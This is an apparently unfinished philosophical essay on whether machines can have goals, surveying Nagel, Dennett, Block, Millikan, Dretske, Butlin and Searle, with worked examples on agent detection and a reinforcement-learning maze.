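Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, wanted to describe goal-directed systems without assuming that they have purposes. He relied on the two marks of goal-directedness, plasticity (reaching the same end from different starting points or by different routes) and persistence (continuing towards that end despite disturbances). One of his examples was the water content of the blood. The kidneys remove more water when someone drinks too much and less when she drinks too little, in which case other tissues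 also release water into the blood.

Both features come in degrees, and a system can have them without always succeeding. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room at the set temperature with a window open but not with a wall missing.

A marble in a bowl seems to have both features too. It settles at the bottom wherever we release it, and it rolls back if we nudge it. Few people would say the marble has the goal of reaching the bottom.

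Nagel answered that in a goal-directed system the disturbance and the response must be able to vary separately, so that only the system's organisation connects them. The weather and a heater's output are independent in this way. If we cut the thermostat's wire, the room gets cold and the heater stays off. The marble does not meet this condition, because its position on the side of the bowl determines the force that brings it back.

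He needed some such condition because he denied that explanations by goals are special to biology. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, one of his arguments was that physicists can describe classical mechanics in terms of goals by using extremal principles. These principles identify a body's path as one along which some quantity is, for instance, as small as possible. If such a description were enough for having a goal, every thrown ball would have one.

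### Missing targets and multiple ends

An alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone has a goal, but the stone does not exist, so it cannot send him the signals that Rosenblueth and colleagues required. The theory could instead appeal to what he *would* do if the stone existed. Tugby (2024) agrees that the cybernetic theory probably needs statements of this sort, but finds it hard to formulate them without counterexamples, circularity or triviality. He compares the problem to defining dispositions such as fragility. A glass packed in foam is fragile, yet it would not break if someone dropped it. Likewise, a torpedo with a jammed rudder would miss the ship even if the ship were there. We could add "unless something prevents it", but then the definition would exclude almost nothing, since a rock would also reach the ship unless something prevented it.

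A different repair puts the target inside the system. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. On this approach, a thermostat controls the reading of its sensor. If someone holds a candle beside the sensor, the room can stay freezing while the thermostat works as usual. This explains how a system can pursue something that isn't there, since the torpedo needs only a signal, and a decoy can supply one. But the approach fits desire less well, because the alchemist wants gold and would not be satisfied with only the appearance of it.

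The other difficulty is that one piece of behaviour usually serves several ends. A thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees, stops the pipes from freezing and uses up gas. We can often find out which end guides the behaviour by separating them. If we move the pipes outdoors, the thermostat does nothing to protect them, so protecting them was never the end that guided it. If a dog is scratching at a kitchen door, we could put the food in the garden and see whether the dog still tries to come in. If two ends can't be separated, we have no behavioural reason to choose between them.

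### McShea's fields

The biologist Daniel McShea starts from plasticity and persistence but asks what physical arrangement produces them. In *Machine wanting* (2013) he argues that all goal-directed systems share a nested structure, in which a smaller entity moves within a larger field that directs it. In a simple case, a bacterium swims up a sugar gradient that surrounds it, so the gradient can redirect it wherever it strays. The bacterium must also move partly independently of the field, because it can only return to its course if it is able to deviate from it. Since the field is already present, nothing in the future needs to act on the bacterium.

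McShea and Babcock accept a conclusion that Nagel tried to avoid. In *Elusive but everywhere*, they apply this theory to everything "from falling rocks to voyaging turtles", and a marble in a gravitational field seems to qualify as well. Elsewhere they use the theory to challenge the sharp line between systems that can intend or prefer and systems that cannot. Others who start from behaviour apply a stricter standard. *The Road to Wanting*, a web essay from If Anyone Builds It on why wanting is an effective way of getting things done, includes amoebas and thermostats among things with "wantlike" behaviour but leaves out rocks.

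McShea does not think that every computer program can want things. He argues that wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, whereas logic leads only from propositions to other propositions, so a machine that did nothing but logic would never want anything. In *The hierarchical organization of goal directedness in thought and action*, McShea (2016) makes the related point that pure reason motivates nothing. For example, someone can know that switching on the kettle will make it boil and still not care whether it boils.

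McShea proposes that human wanting probably involves a mechanism that generates behaviour and is contained within a neural field of some kind. A standard computer might simulate this arrangement, because in principle the containment can be virtual. But he sees reasons to think that goal direction works better when the containment is physical, so he suggests that machines may need a new kind of hardware. One possible advantage is that a physical field acts continuously on whatever is inside it, while a program has to calculate the field's influence at each step. That would be a reason to build different machines, but it falls well short of showing that existing ones cannot want.

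The argument from logic is also weaker than it looks. A functionalist can agree that no proposition is a want. On the computational theory, a desire is a physical state of the machine, and that state can cause changes in other states even though the proposition cannot.

### Goals in cells and flatworms

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, attributes goals to groups of cells. His main example is the planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its whole body from a small piece. A fragment regrows whatever is missing, such as a head or tail, and stops growing when the worm is complete. The cells reach the same anatomy from many starting points, which is what Nagel meant by plasticity.

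In one series of experiments, Levin's group cut up worms and briefly exposed the fragments to a chemical that blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells pass electrical signals. Some fragments grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut up the two-headed worms in plain water, the middle pieces also grew two heads, although nobody had altered their genes. Levin interprets this to mean that the tissue stores a target anatomy in its electrical state, and that the treatment had changed the target. In another experiment, his group disturbed the positions of tadpoles' facial organs. As the animals developed into frogs, the organs moved along unusual paths and formed largely normal faces.

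Levin compares agents by how far their goals can extend in space and time. A single cell regulates conditions in and around itself, cells in a regenerating worm regulate the body's shape, and a person can care about events on another continent. Since he defines goals by regulation, he has no reason to restrict them to living tissue.

A critic can accept all these results and describe them differently. A bowl with two hollows also has two stable resting places, and a push that moves a marble from one to the other has a lasting effect without giving the marble a new goal. Biologists could likewise describe the worm's tissue as a system with two stable electrical states, without mentioning goals. Levin's best reply is that treating the anatomy as a target is useful in practice, because it leads researchers to look for a way to reset the target and let the cells work out the details. The two-headed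 worms suggest that this can succeed. The tadpoles are also harder to compare with a marble, because their organs took routes that normal development does not use. Even so, the experiments are evidence of goal-directedness, and saying that the cells want a head is a further claim.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett asks how we can best predict a system, whatever its mechanism. From the physical stance, we predict it from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it should believe in its situation and what it should want, and predict that it will do what makes sense given both.

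Someone playing a chess computer could never finish calculating the voltages inside it, but she can often guess its next move by taking the intentional stance and assuming that it wants to win. On Dennett's view, if the intentional stance lets us predict a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

The stance also avoids the problem that defeated behaviourism. Dennett attributes beliefs and desires together, so he does not need to match each desire with its own piece of behaviour.

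But if having a goal means only that someone can usefully treat you as having one, goals seem to exist only in the observer's mind. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) replies that the observer chooses a stance but does not create the pattern that the stance picks out.

Dennett begins with a picture made up of 900 black and white dots. We can always describe it by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, we can instead state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Specifying one position among 900 takes about ten bits, so with nine exceptions we need roughly 90 bits plus a short rule. His criterion is that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the complete list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

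His next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell is off. Some groups of cells drift across the grid, and others destroy whatever drifts into them. One could in principle use such parts to build a general-purpose computer, in a pattern of around ten trillion cells, and have it play chess.

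Someone who knows only the rule can predict this pattern perfectly, but has to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realises that the pattern is playing chess can simply look for white's best move. Her prediction may fail if the chess program is poor or stray debris breaks the machine, but it takes far less calculation, and this shortcut depends on facts about the grid. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere. He notes that people have become rich "only by selling the patterns to others", not by betting on them.

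Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett thought the pattern in behaviour can also emerge from many small processes, none of which contains it. If he is right, a machine could have a goal even if no part of it stored a sentence describing that goal.

Dennett accepts that more than one pattern may fit the same person. He imagines Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella and predict her behaviour equally well over the years. Brown then predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his failed prediction as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs. This is much harder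 to accept about Ella than about a thermostat, because she presumably knew something about what she wanted.

### Comparing agents with devices

We cannot tell from Dennett's criterion for a pattern when to prefer the intentional stance to a simpler description. We could predict that a stone will reach the ground by saying that it wants to. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that we would then have to explain why the stone follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics already explains. They turn the choice between stances into a comparison of probabilities.

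A device, in their terms, is a system that we describe by a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent is one that we describe by what it tries to achieve, together with the assumption that it usually chooses a good action for achieving it. Let *D* be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the device descriptions, and *A* the probability averaged over all the agent descriptions. If the observer begins with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives:

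P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. In the agent descriptions, the triangle had one of the balloons as its goal and could make mistakes. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of *D* and *A*, so a lower score means a better explanation.

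| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

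For the triangle that went straight to the balloon, the difference of 6.85 amounts to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The method also classified the triangle that took the clumsy route as an agent, because a simple rule would have been unlikely to reach that balloon. Neither description explained the random path well, but the method still assigned a probability of 0.92 to the triangle being a device, because it allows only two answers, agent or device.

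On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then went to a different one. When agents could have only one goal, the device description scored 64.49 and the agent description 92.14, where lower is better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score fell to 30.30. The result depends on which agents and devices the observer considers, which is why they call the probability subjective.

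Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how the observer weighs simplicity. In the general version of the theory, a description that takes *n* bits to write receives a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A thermostat is near the boundary, because "heat if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, included a network that chose moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short, so a purely reactive system can count as an agent.

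### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an object reaches a certain spot in 9 of 10 trials, starting from a different place each time. All the numbers here are invented. The agent hypothesis is that the object heads for the spot and gets there with probability 0.9. The device hypothesis is that it moves by a fixed rule that ignores the spot, and gets there with probability 0.3. The probability of exactly nine successes is then:

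- Agent: 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.387
- Device: 10 × 0.3⁹ × 0.7 ≈ 0.000138

Dividing the first by the second gives odds of about 2,812 to 1 for the agent. With equal prior odds, the probability that the object is an agent is about 0.9996. Someone who initially thought that one such object in a thousand was an agent would end up with odds of about 2.8 to 1, or a probability of about 0.74.

Another hypothesis is that the floor slopes towards the spot, so that a ball would also get there with probability 0.9. The ten trials are equally probable on this hypothesis and the agent hypothesis, so they are no reason to prefer either, as with the marble in the bowl. More trials of the same kind would not help, but putting a wall between the object and the spot might. If an agent would get round the wall with probability 0.8 and a rolling ball with probability 0.1, and the object gets round in 4 of 5 trials,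 the odds are about 910 to 1 for the agent over the slope.

A sceptic could propose a more complicated device that also gets round walls. Each addition lengthens the description and so lowers its weight, but a long description can still be true.

### Block's table of replies

The most extreme device of this sort is a machine that looks up everything it does. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers who list every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints its next line. When she types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

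The machine can answer anything sensibly, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its clever remarks are the programmers' remarks. He compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but all his moves come from the grandmasters.

Block was writing about intelligence, but we can use a similar machine to test the claim that goals are patterns in behaviour. He argues that his lookup-table method would also work for a robot, because senses with limited precision can receive only a finite number of different inputs in a finite time. A robot dog could have a lookup table that gives a movement for every possible history of inputs. If someone moves the food, the robot goes after it. If someone locks the door, it scratches and then looks for the owner. The table has an entry for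 each of these changes, unlike a film of a dog.

The robot has plasticity and persistence, and we can predict it from the intentional stance as well as we can predict a real dog. A comparison of the kind that Orseau and colleagues propose would probably also favour treating it as an agent, since "it wants the food" is much shorter than the table. Yet the robot works by looking things up. Nothing in it sets food as an end and guides its movements towards that end. To make it stop seeking food, an engineer would have to rewrite an astronomical number of separate entries.

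Someone who holds that goals are patterns can accept the result and say that the robot wants the food. Dennett's chess-playing grid makes this less strange than it sounds, since nobody would find a wish to win by looking at individual cells. But the grid runs a program that evaluates positions, and the robot evaluates nothing. Another response is to dispute Block's account of what is wrong with his machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing.

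Block's conclusion does not favour biology. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but process information quite differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He rules out only one way of producing behaviour, and a machine could use many of the others.

The table would also be too large to build. By Block's own rough estimate, an hour's conversation would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his case only has to be logically possible, and that is enough to challenge a behavioural definition of intelligence or of goals. The mere possibility of such a table matters much less if we treat behaviour as evidence of goals. No real animal or machine could store a response to every situation, so one that keeps reaching an end in unfamiliar conditions must be using a method that needs less storage. Passing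 a short or predictable test is weaker evidence because, as Block points out, a modest table and a few tricks might be enough.

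## The case that goals need the right history

Block's imaginary robot dog goes after food as reliably as a real dog, but programmers chose all its movements in advance. A real dog scratches at the kitchen door because scratching has got it food before. Some philosophers think this difference in their pasts determines which of the two has a goal. They reject the functionalist's first premise, that playing the right role is enough. But they need not insist on living tissue, because a machine can also learn from the results of what it does.

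### What a thing is there to do

Most historical views owe something to Larry Wright's 1973 article on functions, which Godfrey-Smith credits in *Functions* (1993) with reorienting the debate. Wright's basic idea was that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect.

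Wright gave a similar formula for goals, which Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, sets out and criticises. An animal does B for the sake of G if and only if:

1. doing B tends to bring about G, and
2. the animal does B because doing B tends to bring about G.

The word "tends" allows for failure. A dog can scratch at the door for the sake of food even when nobody is home to open it.

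Millikan thinks this makes failure look like a borderline case of success. It is unclear how often a behaviour must work to count as tending to bring about its end. In some species, most mating displays may attract no mate, but they are still for attracting one. She also points out that Wright's "because" does not refer to past causes, and thinks it should.

Ruth Millikan defines a thing's "proper function" by its history. Roughly, a thing has the function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did. Your ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped your ancestors survive and pass on the genes for hearts. A diseased heart that cannot pump has the same ancestry, so pumping is still its function and it counts as defective.

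New inventions have no ancestors, so Millikan adds a second way to acquire a function. If something has the function of bringing about a result, and normally does so by producing an item of a certain sort, that item acquires the function too. Millikan argues that conscious intentions also have proper functions, which match what the person intends. A can opener built on an entirely new principle is therefore for opening cans, even if it has never opened one. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, she explores what psychology would look like if its categories, such as belief and desire, were defined by proper functions.

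Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) cites the philosopher Christopher Boorse's example of a gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it. Wright's idea seems to imply that the leak's function is to poison people. Millikan can avoid this result because the leak is not a copy of earlier leaks.

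Millikan also argues against identifying goals with patterns in behaviour. Suppose we say that a mouse has the goal of escaping from cats because it would get away from a cat in a wide range of circumstances. It would not get away under water or without oxygen, so we have to add "in normal conditions". But normal conditions differ between species, since being under water is normal for a shark. We can't use the average conditions for mice either. If we sent every mouse but one into space, the average would change, and the last mouse would supposedly lose its goal without changing at all. Millikan concludes that normal conditions are roughly those in which the behaviour helped the animal's ancestors to survive.

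A behavioural theorist could reply by listing the relevant conditions, as a manufacturer states the temperatures at which a thermostat works. That avoids appealing to ancestors, but it doesn't explain why those conditions matter and others don't.

### What triggers a movement and what structured it

A heart has a function but wants nothing, so a historical theory of goals must require more than the kind of past that gives something a function. Fred Dretske proposed that this past must also include learning.

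Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause comes before an effect and regularly leads to it. A structuring cause is whatever caused the trigger to have that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. With different software, the same hand movement might scroll the page.

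Butlin illustrates how this applies to behaviour with a bird that learns to eat red pellets:

1. The bird's visual system enters a certain state, R, when there is a red pellet in view.
2. While exploring, the bird pecks at some pellets and finds them good to eat. It learns to peck whenever it is in R.
3. It learns this partly because R goes with red pellets. If R had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would not have brought food so reliably.

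A pellet now triggers a peck only because past learning connected R to pecking, and that connection formed partly because R indicates pellets. On Dretske's view, R therefore now represents pellets, and the bird pecks because it believes, in a modest sense, that a pellet is there. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that the belief leads to behaviour only in combination with a desire, here presumably for food. The belief and the desire together are the bird's reasons.

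A thermostat also has an inner state that indicates something, the temperature, and causes a response. But an engineer connected that state to the heating because she knew what it indicated, so her reasons explain the connection. The bird's connection formed because its past pecks were rewarded, and in this sense a system that learns has reasons of its own.

Dennett objected that evolution or design could have produced the same connection, and asked why learning should be special. Butlin's first answer is that without the learning requirement, simple devices and plants would count as agents. The scarlet gilia, for instance, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so something inside the plant must track the season. Butlin admits that the requirement needs more defence than this. It also has the awkward consequence that a chick that crouches by instinct when a hawk passes over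 would have no reason of its own to crouch.

Dretske once argued that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial does. Butlin finds this surprising because Dretske had written about artificial networks that learn.

### A classifier and a maze learner

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet receives a picture and assigns a probability to each category. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the network's connections to make the correct label more likely next time. Eventually some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and the network has learned to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs, partly because of this correlation.

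AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin compares it to the heart, which performs a function without being an agent.

AlexNet learns by supervised learning, which means it receives the correct answer after giving its own. Its answer does not affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives only a reward, a number that can be positive, negative or zero, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. A good action may earn no reward at the time and matter only because of the situations it leads to.

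A small maze with invented numbers shows how a system can learn this. At the first junction, turning left earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Turning right earns nothing but leads to a second junction, where going forward reaches the exit and earns 10. For each move, the learner stores an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow. After a move it calculates an error:

error = R + γ × Q(best next move) − Q(move just made)

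R is the reward it has just received, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Let γ be 0.9, let all the estimates start at zero, and let the learner correct each estimate by half the error. If it happens to take the right-hand route three times, the estimates change as follows:

| Runs completed | Estimate for turning right | Estimate for going forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
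| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

On the first run, turning right gives no reward and leads to a junction where every estimate is still zero, so the estimate for turning right stays at zero. By the second run, the estimate for going forward has risen to 5. The error for turning right is then 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, and its estimate rises by half of that, to 2.25. The estimate for turning left can never exceed 1, so a learner that picks the move with the higher estimate will now turn right, even though turning left gives a larger immediate reward.

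DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level, used a more elaborate version of this method. Its inputs were the pixels on the screen, and its reward was the game score.

The maze learner turns right because of what turning right makes possible later, and Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental. On his view, a system is an agent if and only if it has learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process that is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode, such as a run through the maze. He holds that all and only agents in this sense have goals. AlexNet could not learn to behave instrumentally, because its answer to one picture has no effect on the next picture. The same reasoning excludes language models trained only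 to predict the next word.

Learning and instrumental behaviour also have to be connected in the right way. A robot with a fixed, preprogrammed route through the maze makes moves that lead to the exit, but it has learned nothing. A network trained by supervised learning to copy the maze learner's moves is a harder case, because it has learned something and its moves lead to the exit. But it was trained only on whether each move matched the maze learner's, not on where the moves led, so Butlin denies that it is an agent. If the engineers switch off the maze learner's ability to learn, he still counts the maze learner as an agent, because its past learning still explains what it does.

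Butlin also excludes a program that receives a complete map of the maze and works out the best route, since it has learned nothing either. This is harder to accept, because the program compares the results of different routes before it moves, which is much of what a functionalist means by pursuing an end. A trained DQN just selects the move with the highest estimated value. Butlin defends his emphasis on the past by arguing that present reasoning cannot be what separates DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much of it before responding. That is a good argument that a system can have goals without reasoning about what to do, but it does not show that a system that does reason in this way could lack them.

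He also says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or what separates an animal's goal-directed behaviour from its habits. The maze learner can have a goal in his sense without any internal state that represents the exit as something to reach. Having such a goal is more than showing a pattern of behaviour, because it also depends on how the pattern arose, but it is less than what most people would call wanting to get out.

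### Baker's argument that computers cannot act

The engineers decided that reaching the exit would earn a reward, so a sceptic could say that reaching it is the engineers' goal and that the learner's goal is only derived, like a thermostat's. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) describes this as the view that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer. He takes one of the strongest arguments for this view from Lynne Rudder Baker.

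Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argued as follows:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack such a perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

To explain the second premise, Baker imagined a millionaire called J. Johnson who loses his memory. He wins the state lottery, then reads that the missing J. Johnson has lost his fortune. He now believes "I am wealthy" but does not believe that J. Johnson is wealthy. Thinking of yourself as "I" is therefore different from thinking of someone who happens to be you. Baker held that to intend something is to have and endorse a thought such as "I shall go home". If Johnson read that J. Johnson was going to appear in court, he could agree that this was a good idea without intending to go himself.

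Baker gave two main reasons for the third premise. The first was that computers follow rules, and no rule leads from facts about a person to the thought "that person is me". Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he was Laius's killer. The second reason was that a person who says "I have heartburn" may be wrong about the heartburn but cannot mistake someone else for herself. A computer, by contrast, might systematically describe a different computer when it answered questions using "I". Baker concluded that a computer's "I" is just another name for the machine.

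Berkich replies that people often form intentions without thinking about themselves. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it would lose time while a sabre-toothed tiger approached. Berkich prefers Donald Davidson's account, on which someone does one thing with the intention of doing another if she favours the second, believes that the first will achieve it, and acts because of these attitudes. The attitudes must also cause the action in the right way. If a man boards a plane to London, Ontario, thinking that it is going to London, England, and a hijacker diverts it to England, he gets what he intended only by luck.

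Berkich also thinks Baker had too narrow an idea of programming. She treated computers like a toy car that follows a route set by notches on a plastic disc. But a machine with sensors and the ability to learn can, in effect, cut its own notches. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity received their destinations from mission control, then mapped the ground and chose their own routes. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort", and he accepts that someone would still have to show that a machine can have beliefs and desires.

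This second reply does not fully answer Baker. She argued that no amount of information about yourself is enough to produce a first-person thought, and her argument applies whether the information comes from a programmer or a camera. A better reply starts from her own view that people do not acquire the first-person perspective by inference either. Children acquire it as they grow up, and Berkich notes that nobody has explained how. Until someone does, we cannot rule out that a machine could acquire it too.

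Baker's argument is about intentions, and a system could have goals without them. Baker later distinguished a rudimentary first-person perspective from the robust one that only persons have. A dog that wants a bone and digs where she buried it needs no concept of herself, because she already perceives the world from her own position. A rover that records how far each rock is from its own wheels seems similar, at least in how it navigates.

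### Dennett on evolved purposes

Baker's argument would also apply to a machine that nobody had designed, so it does not show that having a designer prevents a machine from having goals. Dennett addressed that question directly and denied that human goals are original in any way that a machine's could not be.

He asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. You have yourself frozen in a capsule until then, and you build a robot to carry the capsule around and protect it. Because you cannot predict what will happen over several hundred years, the robot has to be able to find its own energy, recognise new dangers and change its plans. It may bargain with other robots, or do things you would never have thought of. Someone who thinks a machine's goals are only derived would say that all the robot's goals come from your wish to survive.

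Dennett replies that we are in the same position as the robot. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that animals are "survival machines" for their genes. Natural selection designed our bodies and brains, and our desires exist because such desires helped genes spread. If the robot's goals are not really its own because they come from a process that served something else, ours are not really our own either.

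The two cases still differ, because you wanted something when you built the robot, whereas natural selection wants nothing. A defender of original goals can say that a derived goal is borrowed from somebody who already had it, and that we did not borrow ours from anyone. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that the borrower lacks the goal. A woman may want to be a doctor only because her parents brought her up to want it, and the ambition is still hers. She was already capable of wanting things, however, and the sceptic doubts that machines are. The sceptic therefore needs some reason for that doubt besides the fact that an engineer chose the goal.

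A trained machine may also end up pursuing something its engineers did not choose. Suppose a green mat lay at the exit throughout the maze learner's training. If someone later moves the mat to a dead end and the learner goes there, it is not doing what the engineers wanted. Yet we cannot clearly identify its goal from its history, since the mat, the exit and the reward always came together. Moving the mat shows which of them guides the learner now. But a historical theorist who relies on this test is using present behaviour to identify a goal that, on the historical theory, the past should determine.

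### Accidental duplicates and copied networks

Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical replica of him, which philosophers call Swampman. Millikan discusses a similar case, in which a duplicate of you suddenly forms out of scattered molecules. On her theory, the duplicate's heart does not have the function of pumping blood, and when it scratches an itch, the scratching has no purpose. Butlin also accepts that such a creature would not immediately be an agent.

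This is hard to believe. Your duplicate would ask for coffee, look for it in the kitchen, and go to the shop if the jar was empty. A functionalist would say it wants coffee.

Millikan answers that she wants to discover what functions are, as chemists discovered what water is, rather than describe how people use the word "function". People who understand the word "gold" can still mistake fool's gold for gold, and the duplicate would likewise show enough signs of purpose to fool us. She argues that these signs are reliable in the real world, because nothing so complex and well organised ever lacks the right kind of history.

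Millikan's comparison works better for hearts than for desires. Without some reference to the past, it is difficult to say why a heart that cannot pump is defective. A desire seems to have a standard in the present, because the duplicate's desire goes unsatisfied if it gets no coffee. Millikan could ask, as with water on Twin Earth, how this can be a desire for *coffee* when the duplicate has never encountered any. But we could still be sure that the duplicate wants something, even if we were unsure what it wants.

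Copying a neural network is a more realistic test. Suppose the maze learner stores its estimates in a network, and an engineer copies the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to a second computer. The copy has never been in a maze, but it has these weights because they led to rewards for the original. Millikan's definition explicitly covers a copy, or a copy of a copy, of something that performed a function. So if the engineer made the copy because the original was good at reaching the exit, the copy's moves have the same function as the original's.

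Butlin's view is harder to apply to the copy. He attributes agency to particular running systems, not to algorithms, and says that an action must occur because the system "has undergone" the right sort of process. Read strictly, this excludes the copy, which has undergone no learning. But he counts a network that can no longer learn as an agent because its outputs still result from the right kind of process, and the copy's outputs result from the same process. A reading that includes the copy seems better, because it would be strange if the network lost its goal when someone moved it to a newer computer.

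An even stranger consequence of the view is that two networks with the same weights can differ in whether they have a goal. Suppose an engineer trains a second network to imitate the maze learner, and it happens to end up with exactly the same weights. Without further training, the two networks will make the same move at every junction of every maze. Butlin would have to say that only the first has a goal, and the engineer would need a record of how she trained them to tell which one that was. She could predict either network's moves without the record, but she would need it to explain why each of them turns right at the first junction.

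## The case that goals need a living body, a brain or feeling

On the historical view, a computer can have a goal if it has the right sort of past. Several philosophers and scientists think no past would be enough, because a computer lacks something that animals have. They disagree about what is missing, so their claims rule out different machines. John Searle thinks it is the brain's power to produce mental states, which no program can supply. The philosopher Hans Jonas and his successors think it is the need to keep oneself alive. Rosa Cao, a philosopher of neuroscience, suspects that only biological material can do everything a brain does. Others think a thing must be able to feel in order to want anything.

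### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) was responding to some researchers' claim that programs that answered questions about short stories literally understood them. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, the program answers no, although the story doesn't state this.

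Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. A set of rules in English tells him how to match the symbols by their shapes and which symbols to hand out in response. The people outside regard one batch as a story, another as questions and his responses as answers, but he doesn't know this. The rules are so good that his answers look just like a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. The argument runs:

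1. Running a program consists of manipulating symbols according to their form.
2. Searle can manipulate the symbols exactly as the program requires without understanding Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle means his conclusion to cover desires, intentions and every other mental state with intentionality, which is the property of being about something in the world. A desire for water is about water, so if a computer's symbols are not about anything, the computer cannot want water.

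According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that nothing in him would understand it either. That doesn't follow, because a part can have a feature that the whole lacks, just as a car has round wheels without being round. A man who had memorised the rules might contain a second set of mental states that he knew nothing about.

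Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He is right that the reply doesn't show that the system understands Chinese. But he set out to show that it doesn't, and the man's ignorance can't show that if the understanding might exist outside the man's own thoughts.

The robot reply is closer to the question of goals. Suppose the computer is inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are causally connected to things around the robot. Searle again puts himself in the computer's place. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of the symbols he hands out move the robot's arms, but to him they are all just more symbols. He does not intend to move the robot's arms, and he concludes that the robot has no intentions either.

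Suppose the rules send the robot to a tap whenever its tank runs low, and to a different tap if that one is dry. The man inside doesn't want water. But we don't expect a single neuron in a thirsty dog to want water, and it is unclear why we should expect it of the man. Neither a functionalist nor a historical theorist would judge whether the robot wants water by whether the man does.

Understanding Chinese is also a demanding test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions that a robot might have the desires and beliefs of a dog without understanding any human language. Even if Searle is right that no program understands a story, he would need a further argument to show that no program could give a robot a goal.

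### The brain's causal powers

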